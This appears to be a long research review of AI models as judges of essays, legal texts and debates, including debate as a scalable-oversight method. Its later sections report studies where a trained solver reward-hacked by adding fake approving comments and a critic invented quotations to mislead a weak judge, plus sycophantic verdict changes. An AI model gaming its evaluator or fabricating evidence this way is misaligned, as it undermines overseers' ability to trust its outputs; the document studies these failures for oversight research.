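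| Collection | What the model scored | Short instructions | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall mark | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three criteria | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six criteria | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The full rubric improved agreement when the model gave a single mark but reduced it when the model scored several criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. A school that wants to add a paragraph about checking evidence to a long rubric should therefore test whether the addition helps.

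When given short instructions, Llama marked grammar 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. In another collection of essays, it marked content 0.18 points higher. The researchers think the model gives most weight to formal correctness, while people forgive mistakes as long as the message is clear. A pupil with weak English could therefore lose a whole point for grammar, while the model might fail to detect a false statistic.

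The study can't show whether the judge would notice a false fact. Its nine criteria range from vocabulary and syntax to organization and content, and none is specifically about whether the claims are true. A marker could penalize a false fact under content, but the human marks don't record when that happened.

The choice of model can change an essay's score more than any likely penalty for a false fact. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit, two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading to a newer version in the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. If a judge takes 20 points off for an invented study, a pupil could lose far more than that because the school changed models during the year. Averaging several marks from the same judge makes the score steadier but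 doesn't correct for how harsh or lenient the judge is.

The audit also offers a possible reason why a judge's separate scores tend to rise and fall together. When a model scored all the criteria in one request, a common impression influenced the scores, and having it score each criterion in a separate request halved this effect. That result was exploratory, and the researchers couldn't establish whether models are more prone to the effect than trained human raters.

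### Do separate criteria work separately?

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the same problem by intervening inside the models. They used 25 fairly small open models and answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students. The test's six criteria are grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument, so again none of them covers whether what the student writes is true.

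They first took 26 good answers and had a language model damage each one on a single criterion at a time. Two trained raters then identified the damaged criterion correctly in all 104 resulting copies. Next, the researchers compared each scoring model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, for the originals and the damaged copies:

direction for a criterion = average activation for the originals − average activation for the damaged copies

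Adding this direction to the activations while the model reads a damaged essay should raise the essay's score. If the model treats the criteria separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

The choice of direction made almost no difference. Across all comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, on scales of five or six points, which is less than 2% of the typical effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect, whatever was wrong with the essay. The direction for relevance of the argument, arguably the criterion closest to sound reasoning, had no detectable effect.

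If a rubric included a line for factual accuracy, a model might therefore score it on an overall impression of the essay instead of judging it separately, although the experiment didn't test that criterion. The models tested may also differ from those that schools would use. The largest has about 10 billion parameters, none had the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant, and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones (median correlation 0.41). Huang and colleagues add that human raters also let an overall impression influence separate marks, so the models may have learned to do this from people.

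### A rubric that asks for real laws

The rubric for the Polish legal exam explicitly rewards accuracy. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on a set of facts, and 30 of the 100 marks depend on whether they cite existing, necessary and applicable laws. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* compares the marks that the official examining committee and GPT-4o gave to three AI-written judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis for reference.

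The table gives the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, in that order.

| Criterion | Maximum | Examining committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
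| Total | 100 | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have comfortably passed three candidates that the committee failed. GPT-4o and the committee disagreed most about the law. GPT-4o gave all three candidates nearly full marks for legal provisions, even though Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist and the committee found misapplied or irrelevant law in the other two.

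GPT-4o also graded contradictions leniently. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal that the judgment was supposed to decide, an error a reader can catch without legal knowledge. GPT-4o still gave the judgment 15 out of 20 for construction and 9 out of 10 for logic.

Polished language explains only some of this. The committee admitted that the judgments looked convincing at first glance, and GPT-4.1's in particular resembled a professional document. But GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik's text, which the committee found too terse to understand. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to anything that looked roughly like a judgment, much as other AI judges have given strong and weak research papers almost the same score.

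The reference analysis didn't prevent this either. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference greatly helped judges with short questions, where the judge only has to compare two answers. With a long judgment, the judge has to check each citation and each step of the argument, and GPT-4o may not have done so.

This test is small and rather old, with three texts and one AI judge, GPT-4o, from 2024. The errors arose naturally, so without an error-free version of each judgment to compare, we can't tell how much GPT-4o deducted for them, if anything. The committee probably knew that AI had written the texts, which could have made it stricter. The committee's reported comments also aren't entirely consistent, since it faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three but faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case required only one. Still, a few mistakes by the committee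 could hardly explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

### Planted errors are rare in student work

Very few researchers seem to have inserted a false fact, a contradiction or an invented source into a student essay and given both versions to a current model. Singla and colleagues ran a similar test with false statements, but the scoring models they tested are obsolete. Much of what we can say about how today's AI judges handle student essays is therefore inferred from experiments with research papers, chatbot answers and legal texts.

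The nearest recent equivalent uses a student-style project instead of an essay. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked a project that combined a written paper with the code behind it. The researchers made seven copies of one submission and planted a different error in each:

- The code generated random numbers, which the project presented as data from the US Geological Survey.
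- The paper described an adjustment for latitude that was no longer in the model.
- The headline gave a different main finding from the one in the results.
- A test script read the data but didn't check anything.
- The paper credited the data to the wrong organization.
- The paper claimed to estimate a cause, but the model measured only an association.
- A reference to a table led nowhere.

Seven graders marked every version three times, with a report on what happened when the code ran. The unchanged project averaged 95%, and individual graders' averages ranged from 82% to 100%. Only the random data lowered the mark substantially.

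The wrong headline finding should have been easy to catch because it prominently contradicted the results. The invented data were easier to detect than fabricated evidence usually is, because the graders had the script that generated the numbers.

The marks don't show whether the graders missed the other six errors or noticed them and deducted little. Some leniency would be reasonable for a trivial fault like a broken reference to a table, but it's harder to defend for a headline that misreports the main finding. The test also covers only one submission and has no neutral edits.

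## What do judges reward when they score a debate?

A scoring guide for essays may let markers overlook a false date. In many debating formats, judges are supposed to go further and set aside what they know, so they accept a false claim unless an opponent challenges it. Debaters usually call this non-intervention. If judges corrected claims from their own knowledge, the result would depend on who was judging.

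The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) applies a moderate version. Four teams, two on each side, give eight speeches in each debate. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), judges take the view of an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge. They keep to the material presented unless it patently contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. They give some credit to any argument that is neither wildly implausible nor contradictory until another team rebuts it. They give little or no credit to a seriously implausible claim, but speakers still can't expect judges to refute it for them.

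The rules on contradictions are stricter. A team can't take credit for two arguments that can't both be true, and judges may disregard both, disregard one, or treat both as weaker. Speakers also have to stay consistent with the other team on their side. Failing to do so, which debaters call "knifing", doesn't automatically put a team last.

If a pupil delivered the school essay as a speech under these rules, judges would count the contradiction about attendance against it even if no opponent noticed. The claim about the body clock is borderline, because a regular newspaper reader might not know which way the clock shifts at puberty. Judges would probably accept the invented Harmon and Ellery study until somebody challenged it, although WUDC asks them to give little credit to a mere appeal to authority.

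Some organisations make an exception for evidence. The US National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate Evidence Guide* requires judges to vote against a debater who replaces words in the middle of a quotation with an ellipsis. The full text must be available so that an opponent or judge can read the quotation in context.

A model judge that ignores a false statement in a debate may therefore be following the rules. To test fairly whether judges catch planted errors, researchers would have to tell the judge which rule applies and include one version of the debate where the opponent challenges the falsehood and one where the opponent doesn't. Under WUDC's rules, a judge should mark down a contradiction in both versions, but an obscure falsehood only when the opponent exposes it. None of the experiments below were set up this way, so they show what influences judges in a debate, and only indirectly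 whether judges catch errors.

### Rating a speech without an opponent

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how 23 models and human raters scored 631 opening speeches, which averaged about 600 words. Expert debaters gave 152. The rest came from older computer systems, including GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, some of which combined arguments written by people. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

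The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, mainly to the machine-written ones. Qwen-72B and people both gave the experts' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Some of the agreement on ranking may have been easy, since a judge that could only tell GPT-2's prose from an expert's would still put many speeches in the right order.

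The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topic. All five judges they chose for this test rated these speeches above the experts'. The judges included Claude and Llama models, so the result can't be explained only by models favouring text from their own family. No people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether they would have agreed. The comparison may also have favoured GPT-4.1, because its speeches were written as text and the experts' were transcribed from recordings.

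Nobody checked the speeches for false claims, invented evidence or contradictions. The raters only had to say whether each speech was a good opening, so a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it catches errors. Sternlicht and colleagues summarized the reasons Llama 3.3 70B gave for its scores, and the most common were about coherence and strong arguments. A rarer reason was that a speech's use of evidence showed thorough preparation, which can't be established without checking that the evidence was real.

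### Judging speech by speech

A full debate is harder to judge than a single speech because each argument's value depends on the replies to it. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reads one speech at a time. It saves an analysis of each speech and reads the next speech alongside the earlier analyses. Separate copies of this process assess argument, sources and language, and a final step combines their findings into a verdict. For championship debates, a fourth copy assesses how well the teams engage with each other's arguments.

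The researchers ran Debatrix on GPT-3.5, which could not fit a whole championship debate into its input. They tested it three times on each of 22 knockout debates from WUDC and similar competitions. In 16 of these debates, two teams advanced, and naming either counted as correct. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the list of winners.

| Judge | Debates it could finish | Named a winning team |
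|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, whole debate at once | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4, whole debate at once | 100% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, speech by speech, criteria together | 100% | 30% |
| Debatrix (GPT-3.5, speech by speech, criteria separate) | 100% | 52% |
| Picking a team at random | 100% | 43% |
| Always picking the first opposition team | 100% | 73% |

Debatrix beat GPT-4 with a much weaker model, so its method is an improvement. But it did only slightly better than random guessing, and with 22 debates that difference could easily be luck.

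GPT-4 did worse than random because it never chose either of the two teams that spoke first. In 56 of 66 trials, it chose the team with the last speech. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to reply. A judge that applies non-intervention too simply would make the same mistake, since the final speaker's claims always go unanswered. To counter this, WUDC bars new arguments from the last speech and asks judges to consider how well an argument would have stood up to a response from the other team.

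The separate score for sources gained less. For this test, the researchers used 100 debates from DebateArt, a website where visitors vote on who had the better arguments and sources. They coded a win for one side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the other as 1, and measured the judge's error as:

error = √(average of (judge's verdict − voters' verdict)²)

Debatrix had an error of 0.42 on the overall winner, compared with 0.45 to 0.47 for GPT-4. Its error on sources was 0.35 when it compared scores and 0.38 when it named a winner directly. Reading the whole debate at once gave 0.32 and 0.41, so going speech by speech hurt the first method and helped the second. Voters called the sources a tie in 67 of the 100 debates, and a judge that always did so would have had an error of only 0.29. The measure favors calling ties, because when voters picked a side, naming the wrong winner counts as four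 times the error of calling a tie. Still, Debatrix often rated one side's sources as better when voters had called them a tie.

Even if Debatrix matched the voters, that wouldn't prove that the sources were real, and it has no tool for looking them up. In a debate about whether God's existence is impossible, one speaker cited Elon Musk and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson to support the idea that the universe is a simulation. Debatrix counted these appeals to authority as adding credibility.

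### Keeping a record of what each side has said

A judge needs a precise record of what one speaker claimed to catch a contradiction in a later speech. Debatrix may not keep enough detail for this. In championship debates, its analysis of a speech is about a sixth as long as the speech, and its final verdict draws only on the analyses. For example, an opening speech might claim that later school starts raised attendance in every year group, while the analysis records only that they "improve attendance". If a teammate later concedes that attendance fell among the oldest pupils, the judge has no record of the claim this contradicts.

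A better memory would record commitments, meaning the claims and concessions that each side has to stand by. For an invented debate on school hours, part of it might look like this:

| Speech | Side | Commitment | Opponents' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | Attendance rose in every year group | None |
| 2 | Against | Later starts make buses more expensive | Speech 3 disputes the cost |
| 3 | For | Harmon and Ellery found that grades rose by 18 per cent | None |
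| 7 | For | Better-rested classes justified the fall in attendance among the oldest pupils | None |

The record shows that the first and seventh speeches conflict. It has to name the side because opponents are expected to contradict each other. The last column lets the judge apply non-intervention, under which the invented study stands because nobody disputed it. The exact wording also matters, because if the seventh speaker had said "even if attendance fell", that would be a hypothetical, not a concession.

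Such a record roughly halves the number of comparisons, because only claims from the same side need checking against each other. But eight speeches with 20 claims each would still leave 6,320 pairs to check, twice as many as an essay with 80 claims, so false alarms would be a problem here too.

Liang and colleagues didn't plant contradictions, so their results can't show how many Debatrix would catch. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later used Debatrix alongside three experienced human judges to rank AI and human debaters. Their own debating system includes an agent that checks each draft against the side's earlier speeches, so a debater can use the same kind of record to avoid contradicting itself.

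### Judges that agree with one another

Debates have no reliable answer key. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, tested whether a verdict can be trusted when several models share it, using debates from a 2025 competition. AI systems looked up arguments in a database and used them to reply to a simulated opponent. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then judged the replies on four criteria adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice: Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner.

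The judges' scores were closely correlated, especially within a model family. The average correlation was 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Models from the same company may share training data and habits, so adding a second one to a panel of judges provides less independent evidence than a second opinion normally would.

The consensus differed most from the organisers' human annotations on Quality. A statistical model estimated the judges' average accuracy at 0.69 from their pattern of agreement. Measured against the annotations, their average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.24. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the official results are poor on their own. Only 15 to 18% of the replies that the judges passed on Quality had also passed with the annotators, compared with 24% if the judges had passed every reply.

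Miyaguchi and Johnston describe a high-quality reply as factually correct, supported by the retrieved evidence and useful in the debate. A reply can therefore score low on Quality without being false. In one example, the opponent argued that photographs from space show the Earth isn't flat. The system was supposed to disagree, but it replied that other evidence also shows the Earth is round. This was true, but the annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it argued for the wrong side. All six judges passed it on all four.

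Some of the other disagreements may be explained by the judges not seeing the evidence. Their prompt included the topic, the opponent's argument and the reply, but apparently not the retrieved arguments that the reply was supposed to be based on. Without those, the judges could tell whether a reply sounded well supported but couldn't check whether it was, like the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without a source. The researchers recommend scoring factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness separately.

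### How far a good advocate can sway the verdict

A judge in court faces a similar problem with more at stake. Good arguments should be able to change the judge's mind, but the better lawyer shouldn't win every case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured where models fall between ignoring good arguments and always siding with the better lawyer. It used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so either side had a defensible position.

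Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, covering large and small models with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so if its skill made no difference it should have won about half the time. For any two advocates:

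persuadability = |wins by the first − wins by the second| / (2 × number of trials)

If an advocate wins 75% of the trials, persuadability is 0.25. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, it won 66 to 79% of the time. Even with these judges, the choice of advocate could decide a close case.

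A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign, since a judge that decided at random would score zero. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was among the least persuadable judges when it did minimal reasoning. But it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, so it seems to have scored low because it couldn't tell the arguments apart. Every judge sometimes changed its verdict for this legally irrelevant reason. The lowest rate was 11%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

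The researchers tested whether legal content or rhetorical form made the difference by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case, which should help if content matters. When two copies of the same model argued against each other, the one with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but usually by a small margin. Its win rate ranged from 51 to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant by itself. All eight results come from the same two advocate models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

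In a second test, the quality of the advocate usually mattered more in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so they may be better at writing or recognizing good legal arguments about it. This also suggests that content matters, but the difference between countries was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content has some effect but say they can't tell how much form adds. An experiment that kept the legal points fixed and changed only the rhetoric could measure that directly.

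Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments but agreed on only 100, so human judgment didn't settle the question either. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently placed it. The model judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value. The advocates had instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts, so the study doesn't show how the judges would treat an invented precedent.

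### The same question in a different format

The judging format can also change the verdict. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. Each model first answered the questions itself and could stay neutral. It then judged short statements for the two sides, both by comparing them side by side and by scoring each one separately. Finally, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. A tie, or equal scores when the statements were scored separately, counted as neutral.

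The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral verdicts, compared with when the model answered directly. One causal question is whether a man who stopped to help a stranger caused his son's injury in a later car crash.

| Questions | Model | Pairwise | Pointwise | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial issues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −46 | −75 |
| Controversial issues | GPT-4o | −79 | −61 | −58 |
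| Ambiguous causes | Claude 3.5 Haiku | −10 | +50 | −15 |
| Ambiguous causes | GPT-4o | −20 | +20 | −8 |

A model that usually called a controversial issue debatable when asked directly usually picked a winner when comparing two statements about that issue. This can be consistent, because one side can argue better even when the question has no right answer. Some of the ties that appear when judges score texts separately may also come from the scale, since judges that use only a few of the available scores will often give two texts the same score. But someone who saw only the pairwise verdicts could easily mistake them for the model's view of the issue.

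The share of debates called a tie depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8 to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%, whichever model was debating. Radharapu and colleagues take this to mean that judges keep their initial stance. But the figures only show that each judge calls ties at a stable rate, because a judge could call the same number of ties while picking different winners.

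Suttle and Lillis found a similar effect of format with newer models. They asked AI judges to decide each case without any arguments, then showed them one argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, switched sides in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt and in 55% when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier answer. GPT-5.1, at its medium setting, switched less often when the argument came as a reply (11%) than in a fresh prompt (17%). The researchers attribute Claude's switching to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite results, so there is no single user's position to agree with.

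## Does hearing an opponent help the judge catch a false claim?

Competitive debating relies on opponents to expose false claims, because judges are supposed to set aside what they know. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right.

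The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent with everything the judge can check, while an opponent only has to find one place where it fails. The opponent also leaves the judge less to check. If it quotes the school essay's two sentences about attendance side by side, the judge no longer has to compare hundreds of pairs of claims. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best way to win against such an opponent.

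### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge can tell a sound objection from a bogus one. Suppose the opponent always objects, and the judge rejects a claim whenever it accepts the objection. Let *f* be the share of false claims in which the opponent finds the real flaw, *s* the share of sound objections that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bogus objections that it accepts. The opponent makes a bogus objection to every true claim, and to every false claim whose flaw it missed. Then:

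recall = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

false-positive rate = *b*

balanced accuracy = 0.5 + *f* × (*s* − *b*) / 2

If the opponent finds 80% of the flaws and the judge accepts 90% of sound objections and 30% of bogus ones, balanced accuracy is 0.74. If the judge instead accepts 90% of both, balanced accuracy is 0.5, however good the opponent is at finding flaws. A judge that could score 0.80 by itself would do worse by relying on the opponent in the first case. These figures are only a rough guide, because real judges combine an objection with what they already know.

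In the school essay, the judge can check an objection about attendance by rereading two sentences, so *s* should be well above *b*. An opponent can also truthfully say that the study by Harmon and Ellery doesn't exist, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a real study. A judge that can't look anything up can't tell these objections apart, so the opponent doesn't help and *s* equals *b*.

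### Debating a story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories, typically of around 5,000 words. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one, over three rounds of up to 150 words each. The judge read the debate but not the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had read the story and argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

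| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 93% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The estimate in the last row comes from the people who created the question set, because no human judge in this experiment read the stories. The table covers only 47 questions, but every model judge also did better with debate than with the single adviser on a set of 400.

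Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge with no help and one that had read the story. A single adviser hardly helped the model judge, probably because nobody contradicted the adviser when it argued for the wrong answer. When the researchers had the models write several arguments and submit the most persuasive, judges became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with a single adviser.

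Much of the benefit seems to have come from a simple program that checked the debaters' quotations from the story. It marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified if it didn't, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Accuracy fell when debaters couldn't use quotations, because they could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the debaters with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge.

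Extra rounds didn't help model judges either. They did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse after that. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other. The judge apparently benefited less from rebuttals than from having two rivals search the story for the passages that best supported their answers. That is still a benefit of having an opponent, but not the one Irving and colleagues' argument leads us to expect.

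The program checks for exact matches, so it won't catch a real quotation that misleads because the debater left out the next sentence. Some model judges also believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had picked poor quotations, so even an opponent with the full text didn't always find the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work less well without verifiable evidence, because the judge would have no way to discover that a debater had made up an alternative story.

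### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program again checked their quotations. In the other six, which covered subjects such as general knowledge, science, maths and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The models, all now obsolete, were Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four equally strong or weaker models as judges.

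When the article was hidden, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four did better reading the article themselves than with debate. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, both on these questions and on text questions where nothing was hidden. The adviser was easy to beat, though, because it was wrong half the time.

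When nothing was hidden in the text questions, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already work out any point its copies could make in the debate, so the debate mainly added a well-argued case for the wrong answer.

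Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined this pattern in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. According to two later papers on debate, their main finding is that debate between untrained models helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage. A judge that benefits from one critic might therefore gain nothing from a weaker one. Gemma 7B's results suggest that the judge also needs some minimum ability, since it has to understand an objection to use it.

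Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge's logical errors caused 11 of those mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the winner had exploited the ambiguity. Two failures came from poor debating, two from the judge's inattention and one from its logic, and the last question was impossible to settle without outside information. Because the researchers looked only at failures, we can't tell how often judges used a good rebuttal.

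### An adviser who chooses its own answer

In practice, an AI adviser would usually argue for the answer it thought was right instead of one assigned at random. To approximate this, the researchers separately analyzed cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with hidden articles and 84% of the text questions without them.

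A judge with a single adviser tended to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged that answer, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also slightly more of the right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 84 of 100 answers are right. An opponent raises the share of wrong answers the judge rejects from 20% to 50%, but also makes it reject another 6% of the right ones. The judge then catches about five more wrong answers and rejects about five more right ones, so its accuracy stays about the same.

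The experiment had similar results. On text questions without hidden articles, the strongest judge was about as accurate with an opponent as without one, and weaker judges were less accurate with one. When the articles were hidden, judges were more accurate with the lone adviser. An opponent is therefore most useful when false claims are common or when missing one is much worse than rejecting a true one.

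### Training the debaters

None of these debaters were specially trained to win over a judge. A model that learns from a judge's verdicts has thousands of chances to discover what the judge will accept, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent it. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's judgments as training rewards.

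A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right. The judge itself received no training. In the simplest version, it read only the solution. In another, it also read a reply from a critic. In the longest, the solver then wrote a rebuttal. The same model played both solver and critic, and the judge voted eight times on each problem:

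solver's reward = share of the eight votes in its favour

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they served as the reward.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by adding comments to its solutions in which an imaginary judge or critic approved of its work. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. One problem asked in how many different orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The solver answered 128 and added, "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The right answer is 704. The solver had overlooked that the last letter could arrive partway through the afternoon or might already have been typed. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted it. During training, the judge's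 written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when correct answers provided the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak, when the solver's accuracy declined without a critic but held steady with one. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

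The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in cheating.

### A critic that invents quotations

The researchers then weakened the judge so that it would have to rely more on the debate. They stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. In debates with one reply, the critic learned to routinely invent quotations or falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. It put these accusations in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed.

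This kind of fabricated evidence should be easy to detect. The judge had both the problem and the solution, so it could have checked any quotation from them. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used could have done this automatically. A judge that has the source can still miss a fabricated quotation if it doesn't compare the two.

Letting the solver answer the critic made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable. The solver's rebuttals used capitals and accusations just as the critic did, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal gave the normal judge no advantage because its verdicts were already reliable.

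The normal judge resisted bluffs by working through the solution and the criticism step by step. In one example, the solver calculated a minimum from a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out, and the judge checked the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge checked each step and rejected the objection. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge got it right.

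In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training of this kind will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The critic was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

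A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the critic's main problem. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

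Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar training method, with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The experiment used less capable models and easier problems, most of which the solver could already solve before training, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Both experiments used mathematics problems, where a judge can check an objection by working it out. Spurious objections to a claim about history or school attendance could be much harder to detect.

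### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on factual claims. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. They had no source text, and no program checked the debaters' evidence.

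The human experiments involved 507 people, divided among several set-ups. Among those who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among those who heard from a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Guessing could explain much of the 16-point rise, because a group that started at 41% and then chose between the two options at random would be expected to reach 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which isn't clearly better than guessing. But another group went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, with no further gain after discussing them with others. That group's rise wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but it makes it more likely that the debates helped people choose the right answer.

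Eight models also acted as judges. They either kept their own beliefs or were told to hold a correct or incorrect general belief about the topic. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate for the five proprietary models.

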